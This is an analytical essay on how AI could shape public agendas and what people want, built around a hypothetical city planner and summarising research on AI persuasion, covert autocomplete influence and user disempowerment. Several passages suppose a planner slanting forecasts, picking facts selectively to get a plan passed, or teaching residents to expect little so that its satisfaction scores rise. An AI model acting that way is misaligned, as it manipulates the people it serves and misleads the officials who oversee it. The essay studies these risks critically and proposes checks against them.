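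Some of these limits depend on the setter being human. A mayor has only a rough idea of how people will vote on a proposal they haven't seen, and she couldn't easily plan a series of forty votes. A planner that predicts residents' votes accurately would have much less trouble doing both. But it could not get around a rule that the last vote must be between the remaining proposal and the status quo, so a city with a capable planner has more reason to keep such a rule.

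### Take it or leave it

The status quo protects voters only if it is acceptable to them. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied what happens when it isn't. In their model, an official proposes a budget and the public votes yes or no. If the public votes no, spending goes to a fallback level fixed by law. The official wants the largest budget that will pass, though not necessarily out of greed. Their example is a school superintendent who may sincerely believe that more schooling is good for the town.

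Suppose the middle voter wants the city to spend 50 million on care and minds overspending as much as underspending. She will accept up to 60 million if the fallback is 40 million, up to 80 million if it is 20 million, and up to 100 million, twice what she wants, if a "no" vote leaves care with nothing. If her ideal is *m* and the fallback is a lower amount *q*, the official can get up to 2*m* − *q* approved. A majority will vote as she does, even if other voters have stronger views, as long as they all weigh overspending and underspending the way she does.

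The worse the result of rejecting a proposal, the more the official who makes it can get from voters. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge and must knock down the old one first. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can get approval for a new one so expensive that every voter would have preferred something cheaper. A rule that looks strict can therefore increase spending. If an agency's budget falls to zero every year unless voters renew it, voters may approve more than they would if the agency could keep a modest sum without asking them.

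A change in Oregon's law provided a test. Before 1987, a school district whose voters rejected its budget often fell back to very little money, or none. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed districts at least the previous year's spending in cash terms. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that this sharply reduced districts' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with a low fallback. Two of the three had built the original model, but the districts did not control the change in the law, so it is better evidence than a comparison of places that had always had different rules.

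The model also assumes that everyone votes, that the official knows what they want, and that she can propose only one plan. If the council could send a plan back and ask for another, the official's threat would be weaker. The law sets the fallback, so neither the official nor the city's planner can choose it, but the planner writes the forecast of what will happen if the mayor says no. If it tells the mayor that rejecting the care plan will close the night clinic by March, she will accept a much larger plan than if it says the clinic can manage for another year. The forecast is much harder for her to check than the legal fallback, which she can look up.

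### What voters think about

Most people never see a council's agenda. They hear about public problems from other people and the news. Even if a newspaper can't change their opinion about crime, it may still persuade them that the election is about crime.

McCombs and Shaw, in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), tested this during the 1968 American presidential campaign. Between 18 September and 6 October they interviewed 100 undecided registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and asked each what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over roughly the same weeks they analysed the political coverage in nine newspapers, magazines and television news programmes that supplied nearly all of the town's political news.

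The issues that the media stressed most were also the ones that voters named most. The correlation was +0.967 for major news items and +0.979 for minor ones, where +1 would be a perfect match. McCombs and Shaw also looked separately at the 45 voters who leaned towards a candidate. In 18 of 24 comparisons, these voters' priorities were closer to the news as a whole than to the news about their own side, which suggests that they hadn't mainly followed their own side's news.

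McCombs and Shaw wrote that the correlations did not prove that the media had set the voters' agenda. The study compares voters as a group with the media as a group, so it can't show that any one reader changed her mind after reading anything. It also compares only a few main issues, which makes a very high correlation easier to get. Later studies have more often found correlations of +0.5 or above. Newspapers and voters may both have been reacting to the same events. McCombs and Shaw thought this implausible, because few people could follow a national campaign except through the media. That is a good answer for much of the campaign, but it is weaker for the Vietnam War, because a family with a son in the army didn't need a newspaper to know that the war mattered.

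An experiment can separate these explanations because the researchers decide when the stories appear. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to take part in one. Groups of outlets wrote about subjects the researchers had approved. The researchers chose the publication dates at random, so other events couldn't explain why people talked more about a subject in the weeks when the articles came out.

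The news coverage increased Twitter posts on each broad policy area by about 63% of a normal day's volume, or 13,166 extra posts over the week, and the effect was similar across different parts of the population. So news coverage can cause people to discuss an issue, even when the outlets are small. But King and colleagues measured only website visits and public discussion, not whether people came to think the issue more important than others or whether any government acted on it.

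### Where AI already handles the options

People in the segregated South and in Depew's Senate kept issues off the agenda or changed what was on it. AI systems now do some of the work before a decision, including sorting what the public has said, drafting laws and preparing material for legislators. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) describes a range of cases.

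*Consultations.* The civic technology organisation Make.org has been running large digital consultations in Europe on subjects such as peace and defence. The Scottish Parliament is funding open tools for public deliberation, including Comhairle. Sanders and Schneier think legislators could use AI to listen to many more people and combine what they say.

Somebody still has to decide what counts as a theme. Suppose ten thousand residents answer the city's question about the surplus, and the planner sorts their answers under housing, research and care. It could sort 99% of the answers correctly and still leave the river out of its summary, if it put the forty answers that mentioned the river under "other". The city would learn more than it would from an accuracy score by having an official read a few hundred of the original answers and note what the summary missed.

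How often people raise a concern can also be a poor guide to how much attention it deserves. Carpenter recounts a story from the Roman historian Livy in which a creditor's mistreatment of one debtor caused a public outcry that brought the Senate together, and Rome ended imprisonment for debt. A summary ranked by number of mentions would have counted the debtor's case as one complaint. Carpenter also cites research suggesting that environmental justice advocates got American agencies to address fairness when changing their rules. Their comments introduced a different way of looking at a rule, which a summary organised under an agency's existing headings could easily leave out.

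*Drafting.* According to Sanders and Schneier, Brazil passed the first law written entirely by AI in 2023, and within a year the French government had its own model to help Parliament deal with amendments. This is close to the work that gave Depew his opportunity. A system that groups similar amendments affects which ideas get a separate vote. A legislator who supports one half of a combined amendment and opposes the other can no longer vote on them separately, even though the amendment keeps every word of both proposals.

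*Briefing.* By the end of 2024, a fifth of staff in American state legislatures reported using AI, and another two fifths were considering it. Staff and lobbyists decide much of what a busy legislator reads, and Carpenter cites research suggesting that lobbyists may do more to change which issues legislators spend time on than how they vote. Sanders and Schneier would rather have a legislator turn her principles into a bill with a trustworthy AI tool under her own control than with a lobbyist's help. That seems right if she does control it. But if most offices use the same company's model, their briefings will all omit whatever it tends to miss, whereas lobbyists at least disagree with one another. Sanders and Schneier similarly fear that one dominant product from a large technology company could spread through the whole judiciary.

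*Questions about what matters.* In 2025 the District of Columbia Court of Appeals used ChatGPT in interpreting what counts as common knowledge, meaning what ordinary people can be expected to know. Carpenter counts a community's common sense as part of its agenda, since it affects what people regard as a public problem. Similarly, a resident who asks a chatbot what the city's biggest problems are will probably get a short list, and she may not think about what it leaves out.

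A chatbot's list of problems could influence a resident much as a front page influenced voters in 1968, but we can't tell from the Chapel Hill study how much. Voters in that study had nine news sources, which agreed on the big stories and disagreed more about the small ones. A resident who gets her list from one chatbot doesn't have that variety, though she can ask it follow-up questions, which she couldn't do with a newspaper. Researchers could measure the effect with an experiment like that of King and colleagues, by randomly varying which problems a chatbot mentions and then seeing what its users raise with the council.

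Sanders and Schneier's essay describes who is using AI systems and for what, but gives no error rates or measures of political slant. Its cases therefore show that AI is being used for this work, but not how well it performs. In most of them, people also chose what the AI would work on. American health officials, for example, started a programme that pays companies to use AI to quickly reject requests for "wasteful" treatment. Sanders and Schneier point out that the same technology could help necessary treatment get approved sooner. Officials had chosen to pay for faster rejections before any AI system processed a patient's file.

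### Whether AI could widen the agenda

AI might also get more issues onto the agenda. The river may be missing from the council's list because nobody had time to read the complaints. A planner can read them all, and might notice that forty people on one street have reported the same smell, or connect their letters to a rise in skin problems at the local clinic. It could also help a resident who has never written to the council turn her grievance into a proposal the council could vote on.

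Some historical evidence supports this argument. Carpenter writes that antislavery campaigners in Britain and the United States petitioned legislatures to take up a question that many people assumed legislatures could not or should not touch. Some of the social insurance ideas behind the New Deal came from women's advocacy at a time when most women could not vote. People who were losing elections, or had no vote, could still change what later politicians thought possible. Making it easier for such people to raise an issue could matter a great deal, although the effect might take decades to appear.

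But petitions also took their organisers time and effort, and a legislature could infer from a long list of signatures that many people cared. If AI can write a persuasive petition in a minute, a legislature learns much less from one. The council would still have limited time to debate, so it would have to filter petitions more strictly, and it might well use AI for that too. Companies and wealthy people are already good at steering legislative agendas, according to research that Carpenter cites, and they can use the same tools as the woman with a grievance.

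A system that reads complaints will also miss the ones people are afraid to make. Workers at the paint factory may say nothing about the river, even to a chatbot, if they think their employer could find out. In that case, water samples would give the planner better evidence than letters, if someone had told it to collect samples.

The consultations that Sanders and Schneier describe show that governments and civic groups are trying to hear from more people. But the essay doesn't trace any neglected issue from one of these projects to a vote, and the hopeful argument needs that evidence most. An issue that residents raised often but an AI summary left out would support the opposite worry. To look for either kind of evidence, a city would have to keep the original submissions and let outsiders compare them with the list that reached the council.

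Carpenter treats an agenda as more democratic the closer it is to the people's own and the more easily they can challenge it. By that measure, a planner that suggested a hundred neglected issues would help, but residents would still need a way to add one it missed. The city could make the planner publish the proposals it left out, with its reasons, and require a council vote on any proposal that enough residents signed. Residents could then bring the river before the council even if the planner had left it out.

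## AI influence on what people want

Suppose the council adopts a rule that lets residents force a vote on the river if enough of them sign a petition, and nobody starts one. Everyone has noticed the smell, but after two years of discussing the city's problems with the AI planner, most people think a clean river is something for richer cities. The planner never hid the issue or rigged the order of the votes. The city's goals still come from people, but it is less clear that they are the residents' own.

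### Learning not to want something

The political theorist Steven Lukes called this kind of influence the third dimension of power in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). He thought the most effective power prevents people from having grievances by shaping what they believe and want.

One of Lukes's cases came from Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed controls in 1949, while Gary, which depended on a single company, U.S. Steel, waited until 1962. The company hardly had to lobby. Lukes argued that we can still see power at work in Gary, because people would rather not breathe poison if they can avoid it without losing their jobs.

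His argument depends on a claim about what people would have wanted otherwise. Such a claim is easy to make about poison but much harder to make about the city's choice between housing and care. An observer who says the residents' "real" interest lies in care may only be stating his own preference.

People sometimes stop wanting something without anyone persuading them to. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called this an *adaptive preference*, a want that shrinks to fit what seems possible, without the person noticing. He distinguished it from a deliberate effort to want less, such as a Stoic might make. To recognise an adaptive preference, he suggested checking whether it reverses when the option becomes available. A fox who had only adapted would want the grapes again once he could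 reach them, but one who had tasted and disliked them would not.

Adaptive preferences can make satisfaction a misleading measure of success. If the planner tells pensioners every winter that the city can't afford home visits, many will stop hoping for them, and next year's survey may find them more content. A planner that scored plans by how satisfied people were could therefore do well by teaching them to expect little. It would not need a motive to do this, and the mayor who ordered the survey might be pleased with the results. Elster pointed out that rulers can benefit from people's resignation without having caused it, so a population's contentment doesn't prove that somebody exercised power over it.

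### Three tests of acceptable influence

Everyone's wants come partly from other people, so showing that a want came from outside can't be enough to show that the influence was wrong. Philosophers have mostly looked at how the influence works.

The philosopher John Christman proposed, roughly, that a desire is a person's own if she would not have resisted the process that produced it had she paid attention to that process. A girl might be bored when her teacher makes her read poetry but glad of it at thirty. If an advertiser works out from a woman's searches that she is lonely and shows her a car full of laughing friends, she would probably be annoyed to learn why she saw it. An AI planner might give residents more detail about housing than about care because it predicts that a housing plan will pass more easily, and many of them would object if they read that in its records.

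A process that changes what people want can also lead them to approve of that process. Members of a cult, for example, often approve of how they joined it. A resident who has taken an AI planner's advice for ten years may approve of its methods because the advice has influenced her, so it would be better to ask whether she approves before she starts taking it.

One test of influence is whether it bypasses a person's reasoning. A poetry teacher who explains why a line works passes, as does an advertiser who provides a price list, but gold stars and jingles fail. The test is too lenient on an AI planner that gives residents only true and relevant facts about housing but leaves out equally good facts about care. The planner passes because the residents are reasoning normally, even though the facts they were given are a biased selection.

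Whether influence wrongs someone depends partly on whether she could have resisted it if she had good reason to. Advertising does well on this test, since adults ignore most advertisements. Being unable to resist isn't enough to make influence wrong. A child can't leave the classroom, but few people think compulsory schooling is wrong for that reason, and showing a mathematician a proof she can't refute doesn't wrong her. A resident can close the window of the city's AI planner on her screen, but that helps her less if the city also uses it to write the newsletter, answer the telephone and help her fill in forms.

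The examples of the teacher and the advertiser show that no single test matches most people's judgments about ordinary cases. For adults dealing with a planner, endorsement seems the best test, as long as the city explains the process in advance and doesn't accept later contentment as proof. The other two tests are easier to study by experiment.

### How far a conversation moves people

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, most of which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. A short conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

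Telling AI models to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Telling them to appeal to people's moral values worked less well than the simple instruction. Giving the models information about the person added less than half a point on average, although many people expect AI to persuade by studying each person's weaknesses.

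Across the experiments, 81% of the models' checkable claims were accurate, according to an automated checker that the researchers had validated against professionals. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have persuaded people, since a model that the researchers told to make things up was no more persuasive. A model that makes many more claims may simply get more of them wrong.

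A year later, a team with several of the same members tested AI against skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people, who chatted by text without being told whether their partner was human. The AI persuaders moved people about 13 points further than a control chat with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

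| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then trained with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They still lost to the AI by 4.1 points in the next experiment.

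The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to the debaters' speed and length. It normally replied at once with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. Under the limits, it made 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

These findings are mixed on whether AI persuasion bypasses reasoning. People responded to arguments and information, which is how persuasion ought to work, but they could hardly tell which claims were true. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of mind, and people who had heard more false claims were only slightly more likely to think the AI had made things up. A resident who gets 37 claims about housing in 15 minutes can't check many of them.

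The last of the four experiments measured behaviour. People who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional fundraisers could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a fundraiser gave 7 pence more. The bonus was small, but it was the same size whether people talked to the AI or to a fundraiser.

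### Suggestions in the middle of a sentence

An AI system can also change people's opinions while helping them write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that finished their sentences and was set to favour one side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and by 0.19 in the opposite direction with the critical one, which psychologists would call small effects.

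Few people noticed the assistant's bias. Of those who already agreed with it, 10% thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. Jakesch and colleagues called this kind of influence *latent persuasion*, and pointed out that a model's suggestions may favor an opinion even if no designer intended to persuade anyone.

That experiment left open whether people had just learned new arguments. A March 2026 study by Sterling Williams-Ceci and others, including several of the same researchers, addressed this. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study's two experiments, with 2,582 participants. In one, people who read the AI's arguments as a list before writing changed their views less than people who saw them as suggestions while typing. The assistant shifted opinions by nearly half a point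 on a five-point scale, and opinions also shifted among people who accepted none of its words.

In the other experiment, the researchers had recorded people's opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure each person's change directly. They warned some participants beforehand that the suggestions were biased, but the warning made no difference. About three quarters of those who had the assistant still called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

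Of the influences in these experiments, this one does worst on the tests. It worked whether or not people knew about it, and most of them denied that it had affected them. The experiments don't identify the mechanism. People may have inferred their opinions from what they had just written, or the suggested points may have come to mind more easily afterwards. Either would bypass reasoning to some extent. If the city gave residents an assistant for writing to the council, a line at the bottom of the page saying it may be biased would probably do little good.

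### Better ideas that look alike

AI may also narrow the range of things people think of wanting, even if it pushes nobody towards a particular view. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an experiment in which some writers received story ideas from a language model. Readers rated their stories as more creative and enjoyable, especially when the writers were less creative themselves, but the stories resembled one another more than stories written without help. Doshi and Hauser compared this to a social dilemma, because each writer gains by using the model while the group produces less varied work.

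*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that a language model's product ideas were seven times as likely as people's to rank in the top tenth. They were also less varied, and this held in data from three other studies, though the difference ranged from small to very large.

The evidence that AI makes people's writing and ideas more alike is easy to overstate. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that most studies compare text written entirely by AI with text written entirely by people, while most real users mix the two. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a well-known claim that language models give strikingly uniform answers to open questions. The original work had compared answers to one question with answers to unrelated questions, and any set of answers to the same question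 will look alike by that standard. With a fairer comparison, they still found some sameness, and different prompts reliably increased the variety. They don't claim to have settled whether the effect is real.

If five thousand residents asked the planner to help them suggest a use for the city's surplus, each might send in a better proposal than she could have written alone. The worry is that the council would receive forty distinct ideas when it might have had four hundred. One review, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), warns of a loop in which uniform AI output changes what users expect, and so what they write next. This is plausible, but studies of stories and product ideas can't show that people's values are converging.

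### Handing over a judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for AI influence in 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, rather than creating it in an experiment. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could mislead her about what lives there, pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife, or draft a public comment that doesn't express her views.

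A transcript seldom shows what a person's values are, so the researchers measured the *potential* for each kind of harm and had Claude grade every relevant conversation from none to severe. Occasionally asking for an opinion on a moral question counts as mild. A severe grade requires the user to systematically hand over moral judgement, with remarks such as "I only trust your ethical guidance".

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might distort someone's beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of handing over value judgements or personal decisions were rarer, though each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on society and culture, and under 1% of those on software.

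The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.018% of conversations, they found people who had acted against their own values, often by sending a message the AI had drafted, which they later regretted. Some wrote, "It wasn't me." The researchers found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgement, but they could see only one conversation at a time, and people who hadn't noticed their values shifting would not have reported it.

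In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings dropped well below average when people had acted on the advice in ways they regretted, but stayed high when they had come to believe something false. This is the weakness of the endorsement test in practice, because approval means little when the person doesn't know what has happened to her.

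Two of the study's four authors work at Anthropic, whose model did the grading. The model's grades were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The results may not hold for other companies' chatbots. Still, the study is the best evidence so far on how often people hand over such judgements unprompted. It suggests that they seldom do so completely, and that they do it mostly in their personal lives.

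### From single opinions to a city's goals

AI can shift adults' opinions on a single issue within minutes, sometimes without their noticing. It takes several more steps to conclude that AI could change a whole population's goals.

The shifts would have to last, but they mostly fade. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month.

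But people may talk to a planner every week. Suppose one conversation moves a resident by 10 points and 40% of that shift remains a month later. If she had a similar conversation every month and the effects added up, she would eventually be 10/(1 − 0.4), or about 17 points, from where she began just after each conversation. Just before the next one, she would be about 7 points away. Nobody has tested whether the effects add up like this, and the second conversation might only repeat arguments she has already heard.

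The shifts would also have to be in the same direction. An election campaign has at least two sides, and if both use equally persuasive AI, the effects may largely cancel out. The experiments tested one persuader at a time, so they don't show whether this happens. Hackenburg and colleagues note that competition would still leave power with the companies that supply the models, which can decide what positions their models will argue for. In the city, the three groups might each have a capable advocate for their share of the surplus, while nobody pays for one to represent the river.

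People can change their opinion about a policy without changing what they ultimately value. A man who has always cared about old people may start to support home visits when he learns that they keep people out of hospital. Most of the experiments can't distinguish this kind of change from a change in what someone cares about. Opinions on the death penalty, one of the topics in the autocomplete study, are perhaps closer to values, but the researchers measured only short-term effects. Claims about lasting change in a population's goals, or about how a culture might drift over decades, therefore rest on inference.

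The same abilities can help people think. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss their evidence for it with a chatbot. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. This is encouraging for the use of AI in reasoning, but it also shows that a chatbot's influence can last. A planner could likewise ask a resident what she would give up for a clean river, or make the best case against her proposal. The lowest grade on Sharma and colleagues' scale describes roughly this kind of assistant, which offers several perspectives and helps users work out their own values.

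Companies may not build AI that avoids disempowering its users, because users sometimes give disempowering replies a thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues tested the kind of model that companies use to score answers during training. Choosing answers by its scores barely changed how often disempowering replies appeared, so that kind of training would probably not remove them.

Mor Naaman, one of the researchers on both autocomplete studies, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before he asks an AI for help. Residents could do the same before they discuss the surplus with the planner, but this would not be enough to show the city whether the planner was changing their goals. Researchers could detect the shifts because they had a control group, and a city where everybody consults the same planner has none. The city could keep one by choosing a few hundred residents at random each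 year to discuss its priorities with one another and with human officials before they hear from the planner. It could then compare their list with everyone else's.

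## How shared purposes and symbols coordinate people

Suppose the planner has left the residents' opinions alone, and most of them want a clean river. The city still doesn't have a shared purpose, because each resident may stay at home, assuming that nobody else will help clean the river.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* retells an example from the philosopher John Searle. People scattered about a park run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. Dancers performing a piece in the park could make exactly the same movements, but only the dancers are doing something together.

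### Jack and Sue go for a walk

Philosophers disagree about what the dancers have that the runners lack. Michael Bratman and Margaret Gilbert gave two of the best-known answers, and Gilbert's example of Jack and Sue out for a walk can illustrate both.

On Bratman's account, Jack and Sue's shared intention to walk together consists of interlocking individual intentions. Each has an ordinary intention *that we walk*. Each intends to act on the other's intention as well as their own, and to make their detailed plans fit together. If Jack prefers the canal and Sue prefers the market, they don't need to have agreed on a route, but both must be willing to find one.

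Gilbert thinks this leaves something out. If Jack speeds up until Sue can't keep pace, Sue is entitled to complain to him in a way that a stranger walking behind them isn't. Gilbert concludes that they have a *joint commitment*. Each openly showed that they were ready to walk together, and neither can now call off the walk without the other's agreement.

Bratman accepts that people who act together usually owe each other something, but he explains this by the ordinary moral rule that people should meet expectations they have deliberately raised. He imagines a pillager and a lazy plunderer who are clearly raiding a village together, even though the pillager has no right to demand that his partner loot harder. Gilbert replies that the plunderer does owe the pillager more effort, but that this obligation isn't moral.

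Both accounts have difficulties. Against Gilbert, many philosophers think Jack may go home if he wants to. Her account may also be circular, since openly agreeing to walk together already seems like something two people do together. Bratman has to explain how Jack can intend *that we walk* when whether Sue walks isn't up to him. Bratman answers that Jack can count on Sue if he can reasonably predict what she will do, much as he can plan a day at the beach if he can predict sunshine.

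A planner could help with most of what Bratman describes by finding out what people intend and making thousands of plans fit together. It couldn't make the commitment Gilbert describes on the residents' behalf, because they would have to express it to one another. It is also unclear how far Bratman's account applies to larger groups, since his lecture *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* is about small-scale cases. Gilbert writes in *Shared intention and personal intentions* that her view can handle larger ones.

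People can share a purpose for different reasons. Legislators from rival parties can pass a law together even when each finds the other's motives unacceptable. A person can also serve a collective purpose without sharing it. In the encyclopedia's example, the United States funds a graduate student's rocket research to win the space race, but the student wants a career and a mortgage and doesn't care about the race.

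### What a shared purpose is for

People use shared purposes for several jobs, and something that does one of them well may do nothing for the others.

Coordination means getting people to act together when all of them would gain from it, while motivation means getting them to do their part when they would be better off leaving it to others. In *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life*, De Freitas, Thomas and colleagues (2019) make a similar distinction between cooperation that benefits everyone involved and cooperation in which one person is left worse off by helping another.

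A shared purpose also helps people settle disputes over priorities. If Jack and Sue intend to paint a house together, they can argue over green or purple, but they have already settled that they will paint it. In the city, a public promise to look after the generation that built it would give the pensioners an argument against the research park. The promise wouldn't settle everything, because the families could reply that the same generation wants homes for its grandchildren.

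Finally, a purpose can be part of people's identity. The graduate student contributes to the space race without identifying with it, and he would probably work on something else if the funding stopped.

### When to join

Suppose the city asks the residents of one street to spend Saturday clearing rubbish from the riverbank. A resident gains 3 if she joins and the others do too. She loses 2 if she joins and they don't, and gets 0 if she stays at home. If *p* is the chance that the others join, joining is worth

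3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 2

to her, which is above zero only when *p* is more than 40%. If everyone on the street puts the chance at 30%, everyone stays at home, even though they all want the river clean and would all have gained by going.

The city could send each resident a private letter. Suppose the job needs all six residents, and each reads letters from the council 80% of the time. If one resident has read her letter, the chance that the other five have read theirs is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so she should stay at home even if she is certain that everyone who reads the letter will come. With four others, the chance would be 41%, which is just enough. But she can't be certain that the readers will come, because they have the same doubt about her.

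Now suppose the six hear the announcement together at a street party. Each sees that the others have heard it, and knows that the others have seen this too. Game theorists call this *common knowledge*, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Nobody has to wonder any more whether the others have read their letters. They could still all stay at home if each expects the rest to, but a show of hands at the party would probably raise *p* well above 40%.

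*The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* reports experiments on how common knowledge affects cooperation. There were four, with 1,033 participants, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Participants could work alone for a certain profit or try for a larger one that they would get only if their partner made the same choice. In the version described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, a baker decides whether to make hot dog buns without being sure that the butcher will make hot dogs. About 10% of participants took the risk when they had only private knowledge of the day's price. Just under half did when a messenger had told both sides, and more did when a loudspeaker had made the price common knowledge. Common knowledge therefore made cooperation more likely, although many people took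 the risk without it.

### Places and dates that stand out

People can sometimes coordinate without an announcement. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two hadn't arranged a place or time. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such an option a *focal point*. Noon is no better than 2:40, but each person expects the other to think of it.

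A government can also make a focal point. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967, an ordinary Sunday. The psychologist Steven Pinker, interviewed by Yascha Mounk, attributes the switch's success to a date that "popped out of the calendar", but the date stood out because the government had spent months publicising it, with a logo and even a song.

The political scientist Michael Chwe applied this reasoning to ceremonies in *Rational Ritual* (2001). In an earlier article, *Culture, Circles, and Commercials* (1998), he argued that a ceremony's publicity matters as well as the meaning of its words and symbols, which people usually use to explain it. People at a ceremony learn that everyone else has seen it too. People sitting in an inward-facing circle can see one another paying attention. For goods that people like to use together, companies buy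 expensive advertising on popular television programmes, where each viewer knows that many others are watching.

*From weddings to football the value of communal activities* applies Chwe's argument to a presidential inauguration. The shared viewing matters more than the oath, because everyone watching knows that everyone else is watching, and so knows whom the rest of the country will treat as president. A ceremony installing a monarch with no power could work the same way.

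Schools across Russia open the year with a ceremony in which a new pupil rings a bell. In *Ringing the First Bell*, Heady uses the ceremony to argue that small groups can align their expectations through empathy, while larger ones need rituals that mark endings and new beginnings. A timetable could give parents the same date, but at the ceremony they also see several hundred other families turn up.

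### Clans and nations

Chwe's explanation is about how ceremonies spread information. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim thought that rituals also changed how people felt. His main case in *The Elementary Forms of Religious Life* (1912) was the Aboriginal clans of central Australia, whose members spent much of the year scattered in search of food and then gathered for ceremonies. Singing and dancing together, they became more excited than anyone could have alone, a state Durkheim called *collective effervescence*. They attributed the force they felt to the clan's emblem, often an animal, so Durkheim concluded that the clan was really worshipping itself. Seeing the emblem later could revive the feeling.

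Émile Durkheim had never been to Australia, and the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard objected in *Theories of Primitive Religion* (1965) that he was wrong to focus on clans. People lived and hunted in local bands, which belonged to tribes, while the members of a clan were widely dispersed. If rituals exist to unite people who have to cooperate, the bands and tribes should have held them.

Nations pose a harder problem because most of their members never meet. For this reason, the political scientist Benedict Anderson called the nation an imagined community in *Imagined Communities* (1983), though he didn't mean that it was fake. One of his examples is the daily newspaper. Although people read it in private, it gives them a weak form of common knowledge, because they know that thousands of strangers are reading the same pages that morning and they see copies on the train and at the barber's.

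Anderson thought nationalists in Asia and Africa had largely copied models from Europe and the Americas. The historian Partha Chatterjee asked what this left them to imagine for themselves. He argued in *The Nation and Its Fragments* (1993) that nationalists in Bengal had built a culture of their own, in language, theatre and family life, well before they fought the British for control of the state.

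### Exclusion and war

People can use a group's emblem to recognise outsiders as well as members. In 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif took 22 boys to a summer camp in Oklahoma and divided them into two groups, which named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles and made flags. After losing a tug-of-war, the Eagles burned the Rattlers' flag, and the groups began raiding each other's cabins. The hostility eased when the boys had to work together to restore the camp's water supply and move a stalled truck. But Sherif's staff had arranged both the contests and the emergencies, and when he tried a similar experiment the year before, the boys refused to turn on one another. The 1954 experiment therefore shows that adults can provoke hostility between groups of boys with flags and prizes, but not that such groups always become hostile.

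Broadcasts can make killing easier to coordinate, too. During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, the radio station RTLM urged Hutus to kill Tutsis. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages that could receive the signal with villages where hills blocked it, and attributed about 10% of participation in the violence to the station. Militia violence also rose in villages near those with good reception, which suggests that the broadcasts helped people join others in the violence as well as persuading them individually.

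A city with weaker symbols might therefore take longer to clean its river but be harder to turn against a minority. That can be a good trade, but it isn't guaranteed, because people who lose the symbols they shared with the whole city may keep the ones they share with only half of it. Legislators who cooperate for opposite reasons are a more encouraging example, since they work together with very little unity.

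### When everyone has a private adviser

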